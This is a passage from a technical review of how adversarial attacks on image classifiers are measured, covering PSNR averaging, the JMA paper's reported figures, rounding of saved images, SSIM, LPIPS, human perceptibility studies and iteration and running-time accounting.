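Suppose an attack changes one image with an MSE of 10⁻⁵ and another with an MSE of 10⁻³, on a scale from 0 to 1. The PSNRs are 50 and 30 dB, and their mean is 40 dB. The mean MSE is 5.05 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to 33.0 dB. If the images are the same size, averaging the lengths of the two perturbations and then converting gives 35.2 dB.

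Unless every image has the same distortion, the mean PSNR is the highest of the three figures and the PSNR of the mean MSE is the lowest. The gap between these two grows with the spread of the PSNRs. If the PSNRs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s decibels, the gap is about 0.115·s² dB, or about 1 dB for s = 3 and 4 dB for s = 6.

The choice of averaging method can change which attack looks better. A second attack with an MSE of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on both images has a PSNR of 37.0 dB by any method. Its mean PSNR is lower than the first attack's (37.0 against 40 dB), but its PSNR computed from the mean MSE is higher (37.0 against 33.0 dB). The mean MSE depends heavily on the worst images, while images that the attack hardly changed raise the mean PSNR. A single unchanged image makes the mean PSNR infinite, which can happen in benchmarks that count an already misclassified image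 as a success with no distortion.

Both methods are used for video, where the average is over frames. *A Survey of Multimedia Streaming in LTE Cellular Networks* (2018) averages the PSNRs of the frames, while *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* calculates one MSE for the whole sequence before taking the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a single image but no rule for averaging. A median would avoid the problem, because ranking the images by MSE or by PSNR puts the same image in the middle.

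### Checking the two versions of the JMA paper

In the first version of their paper, Tondi and colleagues report PSNR and give a formula that uses H × W as the number of values, although most of their images are in colour. In the later version, they report what they call the MSE but define it as ‖δ‖₂/√(H × W × 3), which is the square root of the MSE.

The tables make it possible to check which formula they used. For JMA with its smallest step size against the one-hot traffic-sign network, the first version gives 37.88 dB and the later one gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Here is what 37.88 dB should have become under each reading:

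| Meaning of the later figure | Expected value |
|---|---|
| True MSE, with the same number of pixel values as before | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Root mean square, as the printed formula says | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| True MSE, with H × W before and H × W × 3 now | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the first reading fits. The later table therefore contains true MSEs, and both versions divide by the same number, although their formulas differ. The published code could show whether this number is H × W × 3 or H × W. If it is H × W × 3, the first version's formula is a misprint. If it is H × W, all the PSNRs for colour images are 4.77 dB too low.

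The 2020 paper doesn't clarify what N counts, because Zhang and colleagues define it only as "the size of the image". The two groups seem to use the same count, though, because when they ran the same attack with the same settings on colour images, their results differed by no more than about 3 dB, and neither group's were always higher.

A reader who trusted the printed formula would badly misread 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ as a root mean square, which corresponds to a PSNR of 75.9 dB and a typical change of 0.04 levels. That small a change is possible in an 8-bit image only if the attack changed about one pixel value in 600, by a single level.

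The close match between the versions is also evidence about how the figures were averaged. If the first version averaged PSNRs and the later one averaged MSEs, a spread of only 3 dB in the PSNRs would make the later figure about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. The distortion may have been nearly the same for every image, the later figures may be conversions of the earlier averages, or both sets of figures may come from a mean MSE.

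The table shows results for JMA, averaged over successful attacks, with the later figures converted back into decibels and levels for easier comparison. The PSNR for 20 flips comes from the first version, and the levels assume the MSE counts all three colour channels.

| Test | MSE | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ECOC | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 22.4 dB | 19.4 levels |
| VOC2012, 20 flips | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 29.4 dB | 8.6 levels |
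| Traffic signs, one-hot | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.9 dB | 3.3 levels |
| CIFAR-10, ECOC | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.6 dB | 2.7 levels |
| ImageNet, 2,000 classes | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.2 dB | 0.5 levels |
| VOC2012, targets from the training set | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.6 dB | 0.4 levels |

At the same step sizes, the MSE on ImageNet is 20 to 55 times smaller than on traffic signs, a difference of 13 to 17 dB, although Tondi and colleagues write that the two are similar. For MNIST, the table lists two JMA settings with complete success, with MSEs of 5.8 × 10⁻³ and 9.3 × 10⁻³. The text instead gives JMA complete success at an MSE of 2.3 × 10⁻³, but none of the JMA rows contain that value.

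### Why the saved image matters

Saving an attacked image usually converts its pixel values to whole levels, which can affect both the PSNR and the classifier's answer.

If an attack raises every value by 0.4 levels, the PSNR before saving is 56.1 dB. Rounding to the nearest level restores the original image, which removes the attack and makes the PSNR infinite. If it raises every value by 0.6 levels, rounding increases each change to a full level, and the PSNR falls from 52.6 to 48.1 dB.

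Larger perturbations are less sensitive to rounding. When the changes cover several levels, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and ½ and add about 1/12 to the MSE in squared levels. For an attack at 40 dB, this lowers the PSNR by less than 0.1 dB. But even a small error can undo an attack that stopped exactly at the border of the target's region.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports experiments in which restricting attacks to whole levels made almost no difference when the distortion was large. When the distortion was small, rounding had a noticeable effect on it and could also lower the success rate, especially for iterative attacks that end close to the border. C&W and a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that limits the Euclidean length of the distortion failed in tests that required whole levels, but not in tests that allowed any value.

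*DMS* (2024) measures how many attacks survive conversion to whole levels. It tested seven white-box attacks on three networks, using 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacked images were converted in several ways. "Truncating" drops the fraction, "rounding" picks the nearest level and "upper" always moves up to the next level. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the network still misclassified after conversion.

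| Dataset and network | C&W, truncating | C&W, rounding | PGD, rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Inception-v3 | 88.6% | 24.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 73.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 94.3% | 73.7% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 27.2% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 75.3% | 33.7% | 95.5% |

Rounding to the nearest level is the most accurate method but does the most harm to C&W, probably because C&W makes very small changes and rounding erases any change of less than half a level. Truncating erases small increases but turns every small decrease into a decrease of a full level, so about half of the perturbation survives in an enlarged form. "Upper" does the same for increases, and its results are within about 1.3 points of those for truncating. Both methods give a better survival rate than rounding to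 the nearest level, but they add more distortion. If half of the values end up one level lower, the PSNR is 51.1 dB, however high it was before.

The PGD results do not show that rounding is harmless for small perturbations. The study allowed PGD changes of up to 0.3, which is about 76 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely. PGD may have made much smaller changes, but unlike C&W, it has no term that shrinks the perturbation.

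Stopping an attack early also seems to make its examples less likely to survive rounding, because an image that has only just become adversarial can stop being so after a small change. In separate tests of C&W on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the search stopped early and only about 40% of the examples survived rounding, compared with 73.7% in the main results.

All these tests are untargeted, so an image still counts as a success if rounding moves it into a different wrong class. In a targeted attack it would be a failure, so the losses from rounding could be larger.

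An attacker can often restore an attack that fails after rounding. Carlini and Wagner do this by changing one pixel value at a time to search for better whole-number solutions. The method proposed in *DMS* instead uses the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional value up or down, then shifts selected values by one more level if the attack still fails. With this method, 99.3% of the C&W examples against Inception-v3 still worked on CIFAR-100 and 97.6% on ImageNet. C&W can therefore produce working image files despite its low figures for plain rounding, but a success rate measured before rounding may not apply to those files.

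The conversion method mattered much less for attacks that transfer to another network. The gradient-based method raised the success rate by only about one percentage point on average across all the scenarios.

The simplest safeguard is to save the image, reload it, and calculate both the success rate and the PSNR from that copy. The format has to be the one the attacker would use, since JPEG compression alters the image further. An attacker who can feed values directly into the network does not need to round them, and formats such as TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractional values.

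The algorithms published by Zhang and colleagues and by Tondi and colleagues have no rounding step. For changes of about three levels, as on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, rounding would barely affect the PSNR. JMA's results on VOC2012 with targets from the training set are more doubtful, because the typical change is only 0.4 levels. If the changes followed a bell curve and the original pixel values were whole levels, rounding would return about 81% of the values to their originals and leave the rest a full level away. The PSNR would fall from 56.6 to about 55.4 dB, even though most of the perturbation had vanished. JMA's final images also lie close to the decision boundary, so its 100% success rate in this test might not hold once the images are rounded and saved.

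## How well PSNR reflects visible distortion

Two attacked images can have the same PSNR and look very different, because PSNR depends only on the average squared change per value. It stays the same if the changes move to another part of the image, form another pattern or shift to another colour channel, though a viewer may notice any of these differences.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attack changes every value by 2 levels, the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is 42.1 dB. If it changes only 20 pixels, but by 100 levels in all three channels, the MSE is 3.99 and the PSNR is again 42.1 dB. The first change is very hard to see, but the second is obvious if, for example, it puts 20 bright dots on a dark sky.

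Scattered changed pixels are much harder to see in a photograph of gravel than in a smooth image, because texture hides small irregularities. They may also pass for dust, while 20 changed pixels side by side form a visible mark. People are less sensitive to changes in blue than in green. Raising every green value by 8 levels gives the same PSNR as raising every blue value by 8 levels, but it changes luminance about five times as much.

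PSNR can also be low when people see hardly any difference. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of slightly rotating or shifting an image, which leaves it looking almost the same but produces a large distance between the pixel values. If neighbouring pixels in a photograph typically differ by 15 levels, shifting the photograph by one pixel gives a PSNR of about 24.6 dB.

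### What SSIM adds

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004 to compare small patches of two images instead of single pixels. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the altered image, the formula is

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two patches. The constants, usually C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)², prevent division by almost zero in dark or flat patches. For L = 255, they are about 6.5 and 58.5. The program slides the patch, often 11 × 11 pixels, across the image and averages the results. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, explains that SSIM compares luminance, contrast and structure, and ranges from −1 to 1. Identical images score 1.

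The table lists four changes to a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels with a mean pixel value of 100. The formula gives all four a PSNR of 42.1 dB.

| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Every value rises by 2 levels | 0.9998 |
| Every value moves up or down by 2 levels at random, textured image (standard deviation 20) | 0.995 |
| The same random changes, completely flat image | 0.936 |
| A block of 4 × 5 pixels changes by 100 levels | above 0.99 |

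Unlike PSNR, SSIM distinguishes noise on a flat surface from the same noise on a textured one. But its average stays above 0.99 for the block, probably the easiest of the four changes to see, because less than 0.5% of the patches contain any part of it. Many programs also convert images to greyscale before calculating SSIM, which removes any colour change that doesn't affect brightness.

The later version of the JMA paper includes SSIM for some tests. On VOC2012 with a ResNet-50 network, Tondi and colleagues report these averages:

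| Attack | Target | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemA-ML | from the training set | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40.3 dB | 0.969 |
| MLA-LP | from the training set | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 34.6 dB | 0.964 |
| JMA | ten random flips | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 36.2 dB | 0.916 |

MLA-LP distorts its images more than JMA does according to PSNR, but less according to SSIM. This is not a fair comparison of the attacks, because JMA had the harder task and the MLA-LP averages cover only the 22% of images on which it succeeded. SemA-ML and MLA-LP had the same task, though they may have succeeded on different images. Their MSE differs by a factor of almost four, while their SSIM is nearly equal.

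Differences in texture between the two sets of images could explain part of the reversal. If both perturbations were random noise, the SSIM formula would give these values for patches with a standard deviation of about 17 levels in the MLA-LP images and 7 in the JMA images. That gap seems large for two samples from one dataset, so the perturbations probably differ in pattern as well.

### What LPIPS adds

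Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. The program feeds both images into a network trained for image classification, such as AlexNet, and reads the activations at several layers. The distance is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(y))‖²

where aₗₚ is the list of activations at position p of layer l, scaled to length 1, and Hₗ × Wₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights wₗ determine how much each type of feature counts (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. Identical images have a distance of 0, and higher values mean a larger difference.

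LPIPS can respond to edges, textures and patterns because its features cover areas larger than single pixels. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for perturbations that people could add to their photographs to stop others from training face recognition on them. Two methods had almost equal PSNR (32.9 and 32.7 dB) and SSIM (0.912 and 0.917), but their LPIPS values were 0.104 and 0.161. The perturbation with the lower LPIPS consisted of fine grain, and the other of broader, smoother structures.

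LPIPS also has weaknesses. Its values depend on the network used to compute them, so values from AlexNet and from a larger network are not comparable. LPIPS may also overstate how visible adversarial perturbations are, since these are designed to change a network's activations while changing little that people can see.

*Anti-I2V* (2026) shows how the choice of measure can affect a claim about visibility. The method alters photographs in Lab, a colour space that separates lightness from colour, to protect them from image-to-video programs. Its PSNR of 32.2 dB was the second lowest of six methods, and its SSIM of 0.80 was the lowest. The paper argues that people notice such colour changes less than these scores suggest. This is plausible, but LPIPS supports it only weakly, because the method ranked third of six with 0.200, close to the best score of 0.191. A test with human viewers would be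 better evidence.

### Early studies with human viewers

Most attacks measure a perturbation with an Lp norm. L0 counts the changed values, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest single change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. This applies to PSNR too, because for images of a given size, PSNR is L2 on a logarithmic scale.

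*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) points out that Sharif and colleagues had tested only these three norms. The 2019 study covered every p from 0 to infinity, as well as SSIM, a distance based on deep-network features, and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness would have to move to turn one image into the other. It found that none of them fitted people's judgements. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used p-norms in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and only a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that the norms match human perception.

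Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) reached a much more favourable result for PSNR in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They attacked each of 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths, which gave 360 images. Under controlled lighting, eighteen people saw each attacked image next to its original and rated the distortion from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how closely some of the measures followed the average ratings.

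| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

PSNR had the second-highest linear correlation of all 18 measures. Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and that quality metrics should replace them, but their figures support this mainly for L∞. All the images were 299 × 299 pixels, so PSNR and L2 rank them in the same order and therefore have identical rank correlations. Their linear correlations differ only because the curve that Fezza and colleagues fitted to the ratings suits PSNR's logarithmic scale better.

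The two 2019 studies probably reached different conclusions because they used different ranges of distortion. Fezza and colleagues deliberately included everything from invisible changes to severe damage, and almost any measure can distinguish a severely damaged image from an intact one. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested small changes, the kind an attacker would use to avoid notice. Fezza and colleagues also used six similar attacks, all of which follow the network's gradients and add something like noise.

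Three smaller pieces of evidence from the same period concern other measures:

- In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people looked at altered traffic signs and small photographs and picked the five closest to the original. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from one based on L1, the sum of the absolute changes.
- *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested perturbations that added noise, imitated JPEG compression, bent the image slightly or changed its colours. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ability to see the changes.
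- *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) found that people detected more altered faces as the limit on pixel changes rose. However, neither the average size of the change nor DSSIM, a distance based on SSIM, captured how visible the attacks were.

### Recent studies

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 346 participants. It tested six attacks that have no limit on pixel changes. Three recolour the image, and three use diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They judged each photograph by itself, although random selection meant that some participants could come across both the real and attacked versions of the same photograph.

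If people's ratings of real and attacked images do not differ significantly, the attack may be invisible, or the study may have been too small to show a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore counted an attack as imperceptible only if two tests showed that the average ratings differed by less than 0.2 points in either direction. None of the six attacks met this criterion, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points.

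The researchers then calculated 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, for each attacked image and compared them with people's ratings. The table shows the measure with the highest rank correlation with these ratings for each attack. TOPIQ and PieAPP are learned measures of image quality. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the number of participants and images.

| Attack | Average rating, real | Average rating, attacked | Ratings per attacked image | Best measure | Rank correlation |
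|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 0.92 | −1.06 | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| cAdv (colour) | 0.92 | −1.67 | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF (colour) | 1.03 | −1.69 | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 0.59 | −0.52 | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 0.72 | −1.16 | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 |

PSNR was the best of the 15 measures for NCF, but its correlation was only 0.15. LPIPS was not the best for any attack, despite its high correlation in 2020. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can reliably replace human judgement.

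These correlations are far below the 0.96 that Fezza and colleagues found for PSNR, partly because of how the study was designed. Most attacked images had only two or three ratings, and individual ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation. Noise can't fully explain the gap, however, because the AdvPP images had more than ten ratings each and the best correlation was 0.10. The raters also had a different task. They judged whether a single image looked edited, whereas people who see both versions side by side can judge how much has changed. A photograph can differ greatly from its original and still look natural. PSNR was designed to compare an image with its original, so it is unreasonable to expect it to predict whether a recoloured wall looks realistic.

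Studies of ordinary pixel noise test distortions closer to those of the attacks in the JMA tables. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to spot attacked images in which each pixel value could change by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. People almost always missed the smallest changes and often noticed those of up to 8 levels.

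*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a three-choice test in which people had to identify the altered face. They were right 35% of the time with a limit of 4 levels, about the same as guessing, and 60.8% of the time with a limit of 8. If they guessed at random whenever they saw no difference, the 60.8% means they saw the change in about 41% of cases.

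Ranking attacks by PSNR can place a more noticeable attack ahead of a less noticeable one. The clearest evidence comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that describe and answer questions about images. With the same limit of 16 levels, people flagged 84% of the images from AnyAttack and 54% of those from SSA-CWA, even though the SSA-CWA images had the larger average L2 distance (0.061 compared with 0.057). These distances appear to be root mean square changes on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the PSNRs about 24.9 dB for AnyAttack and 24.3 dB for SSA-CWA.

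### Is there a threshold for invisibility?

A common rule of thumb is that people cannot see distortion when the PSNR is above a certain value, often 30 or 40 dB. The studies of pixel noise allow a rough test of this rule. Where a study gives only a limit on pixel changes, the table shows the lowest PSNR that limit allows, so the true value may be higher.

| Images and limit | PSNR | Result |
|---|---|---|
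| Attacked images, 1 level | at least 48.1 dB | people almost always missed the change |
| Faces, 4 levels | at least 36.1 dB | 35% correct (guessing gives 33%) |
| Faces, 8 levels | at least 30.1 dB | 60.8% correct (guessing gives 33%) |
| SSA-CWA, 16 levels | about 24.3 dB | people flagged 54% |
| AnyAttack, 16 levels | about 24.9 dB | people flagged 84% |

People often saw changes on faces with a PSNR above 30 dB, so a threshold of 30 dB does not ensure that changes are invisible. *Unlearnable Faces* calls its perturbations imperceptible at the images' native resolution. It limits them to 8 levels, and two of them have a PSNR of about 33 dB. The results for faces with the same limit make this claim doubtful, although the images, perturbations and viewing conditions were different.

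A threshold of 40 dB is safer for noise that covers the whole image, and the table contains no counterexample, but the threshold does not exclude local marks. The 20 bright dots in the example above have a PSNR of 42.1 dB. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 47.0 dB in an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 69.2 dB in an image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. No fixed threshold can exclude such marks at every image size, because the PSNR for a mark of a given size rises as the image gets larger.

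Thresholds for SSIM and LPIPS have similar problems. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average SSIM of 0.85 with a limit of 8 levels, while the two methods in *Unlearnable Faces* score above 0.91 with the same limit. As the limit rises to 16 and 32 levels, the SSIM in *RAID* falls to 0.63 and 0.47, and LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40. *RAID* does not call even the weakest of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance shows only that the measured distortion is small.

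Visibility also depends on how people look at an image. Someone who can zoom in, or switch quickly between the original and altered images, will find changes that a person scrolling past would miss. A claim that an attack is invisible therefore needs a test under the conditions in which people would see the images.

### Why typical values differ between datasets

In the JMA paper, successful attacks on MNIST mostly have a PSNR of about 20 to 24 dB. On VOC2012 with targets from the training set, JMA's PSNR is 57 dB with the smallest step size and 45 dB with the largest.

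Image size explains most of the 34.2 dB difference between JMA's PSNR on MNIST (22.4 dB) and on VOC2012 (56.6 dB). An MNIST image has 784 values, while a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the usual input for Inception-v3, has 268,203. A perturbation of the same Euclidean length therefore has a PSNR 25.3 dB higher on the larger image. If the networks used these input sizes, the remaining 9 dB come from the shorter perturbation on VOC2012, which has a length of about 0.8, compared with 2.1 on MNIST.

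MNIST attacks need larger perturbations partly because the images are simple. A digit consists of a few bright strokes on a black background, and making a classifier label a 1 as a 3 usually takes substantial changes to those strokes or the space around them. Tondi and colleagues remark that a low PSNR is unavoidable on MNIST, particularly for targeted attacks. The black background also has no texture to hide the changes, so a typical change of 19 levels is likely to show as grey smudges. Checking whether people still read the digit correctly may be more useful for MNIST than measuring PSNR.

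PSNR depends on the task as much as on the dataset. On VOC2012, JMA's PSNR falls from 56.6 dB for targets from the training set to 29.4 dB when all 20 labels must change. A PSNR of 35 dB would therefore be poor for the easy VOC2012 task, good for the hardest one and exceptional for MNIST. Readers can learn little about an attack or its visibility by comparing its PSNR with typical values from another dataset.

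### When PSNR is still useful

PSNR takes very little computation and needs no participants or extra network. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack with their method costs about £215 for 50 participants, who each spend around 18 minutes. Anyone who has the images and knows the conventions can reproduce a PSNR value exactly, whereas SSIM depends on the patch size and colour conversion, and LPIPS depends on the network.

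PSNR also measures the distortion that C&W, the ECOC attack and JMA are designed to minimise, so it shows how well they minimise it, whether or not people can see the distortion. For the same reason, it favours these attacks over MLA-LP, which has a different objective.

It works best for similar perturbations of the same images. On NUS-WIDE with targets from the training set, JMA reached every target with three different settings, so the averages for all three cover every attacked image:

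| JMA step size | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.2 dB | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4 dB | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.2 dB | 0.994 |

The largest step size causes the most distortion by both PSNR and SSIM. But SSIM is so close to 1 that its values for the two smaller step sizes are the same to three decimal places, although the MSE differs by half. People probably could not see that difference, but it still shows that the smaller steps led to a more efficient attack.

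## Iteration counts, model passes and running time

JMA's smallest step size caused the least distortion on NUS-WIDE, but it took 14.2 seconds per image, about three times as long as the largest step size (4.8 seconds). Four different quantities describe what an attack costs, and papers often use the word "iterations" for more than one of them:

- The iteration budget is the maximum number of updates that the researcher allows for each image.
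- The iterations used are the updates that the attack makes before it stops.
- Model passes are the forward evaluations of the classifier plus the backward gradient calculations.
- Running time is the number of seconds the attack takes on a particular computer.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tondi and colleagues report the number of model passes.

### What one iteration can contain

A basic gradient attack makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations require 200 passes. Many attacks use more computation in each iteration.

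In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) put a second search inside each iteration. Before every update, their method searches for the nearby image on which the attack works worst, then improves the attack on that image. Their settings imply that this inner search takes eight steps in most tests. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, so one iteration takes nine calculations instead of one, and 400 iterations take 3,600. They also tested a version that skips the inner search for roughly the first 100 iterations, which reduces the total to about 2,800. Their plots compare the method with simpler attacks at the same number of iterations. With the same number of gradient calculations, a plain attack could run for 3,600 iterations, though it might stop improving long before that.

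Attacks that transfer to other networks often differ in how many model passes they need per iteration. The method in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) needs two forward passes per iteration, while three rival methods need at least five. Over 300 iterations, that is 600 forward passes compared with at least 1,500. Cinà and colleagues therefore limit model passes instead of iterations in their benchmark.

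Restarts also multiply the number of updates. If an attack aims at each of nine wrong classes from five random starting points, it runs 45 times per image, and a limit of 100 iterations per run allows 4,500 updates. Searching for a good penalty weight λ has the same effect. Trying ten weights with up to 2,000 updates each allows 20,000 updates, although a table may list only "2,000".

Attackers who can't see inside a classifier have to send it images and read its answers, so papers on these attacks usually count queries to the classifier. This count excludes computation on the attacker's own machine. In *SoK*, a review of 164 such attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) discuss a published attack that needed 1,242 queries on average and used four surrogate networks to choose them. They instead attacked the surrogates first and ran an existing query attack only on the images that failed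 to transfer. This reduced the average to 117 queries, not counting the computation on the surrogates.

### The cost of a JMA iteration

JMA needs the full Jacobian, which has one row for each output of the network. A standard backward pass produces one row, so a network with 32 outputs needs 32 backward passes per update. Programs can compute several rows at once, which shortens the running time without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

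After computing the Jacobian, JMA has to find the smallest perturbation that moves the image into the target's region, with one constraint for each competing output. With 20 independent labels, that would be about a million constraints. Tondi and colleagues instead require each label's bit to be on the correct side of its threshold, which takes 20 constraints.

The number of outputs has a large effect on running time. On Tondi and colleagues' network with 2,000 classes, JMA averaged only 12.11 iterations but took 160 seconds, or about 13 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.15 seconds on the one-hot traffic-sign network. They attribute the longer time to the constraint problem. The Jacobian is also very large, with about 300 million entries if the images have 224 × 224 pixels. The 2,000-class network also has a different architecture, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

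### How the JMA paper counts iterations

JMA tries the full predicted perturbation first and takes a short step only if that misses. Its final search back from the target takes six binary-search steps, which locate the border to within 1/64 of the last perturbation. Tondi and colleagues calculate the number of iterations as

iterations = (v − 1) + 6

where v is the number of times JMA computed the Jacobian and updated the image. An attack that succeeds on the first update therefore counts as six iterations, all of them binary-search steps that need only a forward pass.

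An average close to 6 iterations means that most images needed only one update. On CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.5, JMA succeeded on every image with an average of 6.10 iterations. Each image that needed more than one update took at least 7 iterations, so at least 90% of the images needed only one. For VOC2012 targets from the training set, the lowest average was 6.42, so at least 58% of the images needed only one.

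The step size should not affect this share, because the published algorithm always tries the full perturbation first. With a step size of 0.05, however, the CIFAR-10 average was 14.78. The two averages are compatible if the images that missed on the first try, at most 10% of the total, needed at least about 88 more updates each. Tondi and colleagues explain in a footnote that a weak step may fail when a single full step would work. This suggests that their program may use the short step from the start, unlike the published algorithm.

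The counting rule differs for C&W, ML-C&W and the ECOC attack, which repeat the optimisation for several values of λ. The later version of the JMA paper counts only the iterations at the final value. In the first version, the limit applies to the number of search steps multiplied by the updates per step, so a setting of "10, 2,000" would allow 2,000 updates in total instead of 20,000. Yet both versions report the same iteration counts.

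The running times mostly support the later description. LOTS has no search over λ, and on the ECOC traffic signs it took about 0.25 seconds per iteration. At that speed, the ECOC attack could have made about 9,400 updates in its 2,313 seconds, far more than 2,000. But on the one-hot network, C&W took about 0.53 seconds per counted iteration whether it tried five or ten values of λ. If the time covered the whole search and the count only the last part, doubling the number of values should have roughly doubled the time per counted iteration. The counts may therefore not mean the same thing in every test.

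### One comparison, four ratios

On ECOC traffic signs, JMA succeeded on 98% of the images and the ECOC attack on 93%, with similar distortion. How much cheaper JMA was depends on the measure:

| Measure | JMA | ECOC attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates allowed | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Iterations counted | 29.15 | 1,089 | 37 |
| Model passes (estimated) | about 830 | at least 2,180 | at least 2.6 |
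| Seconds | 9.41 | 2,313 | 246 |

The number of updates allowed for the ECOC attack comes from the later version's description. The estimate for JMA assumes that each update needs one backward pass for each of the 32 code bits. JMA's average of 29.15 iterations corresponds to 24.15 updates, or about 773 backward and 54 forward passes. The estimate for the ECOC attack counts one forward and one backward pass per counted iteration. It is a minimum because it excludes passes made at earlier values of λ. If the ECOC attack made 9,400 updates, it would need about 23 times as many passes as JMA.

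JMA needs less computation than the ECOC attack by every measure, but "37 times fewer iterations" is not an accurate measure of the difference. The ratio overstates JMA's advantage in one respect, since each JMA iteration usually involves more model passes, but it also leaves out most of the ECOC attack's search, which makes the advantage look smaller.

Iteration counts can also put attacks in the wrong order. These are the results for the ECOC traffic signs, using the setting with the highest ASR for each attack except JMA, for which the table shows the setting just discussed:

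| Attack | ASR | Iterations counted | Seconds | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | 98% | 29 | 9.4 | 0.32 |
| LOTS | 40% | 395 | 98 | 0.25 |
| C&W | 31% | 782 | 1,454 | 1.9 |
| ECOC attack | 93% | 1,089 | 2,313 | 2.1 |
| ML-C&W | 78% | 111 | 2,973 | 27 |

ML-C&W has the second-lowest iteration count but the longest running time. Its 27 seconds per iteration is implausibly long for a single gradient step on small photographs. If it ran 1,000 updates for each of ten values of λ, each update would have taken about 0.3 seconds, close to the figure for LOTS.

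JMA can need fewer iterations than another attack and still take longer. Compared with SemA-ML on NUS-WIDE, with targets from the training set, JMA used fewer iterations at all three step sizes (12 to 27, compared with 36). But it was faster only with the largest step size, taking 4.8 seconds compared with 5.1. With the other two, it took 9.4 and 14.2 seconds. Tondi and colleagues describe JMA as less complex than SemA-ML in this test, which is true of iterations but holds for time only at the largest step size. However, JMA succeeded on every image, while SemA-ML succeeded on only 20%.

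### How far to trust the seconds

Someone waiting for a result cares about running time, but it depends on the hardware and the program as well as the attack. Although Tondi and colleagues used one type of graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, some of their timings are still hard to compare across datasets.

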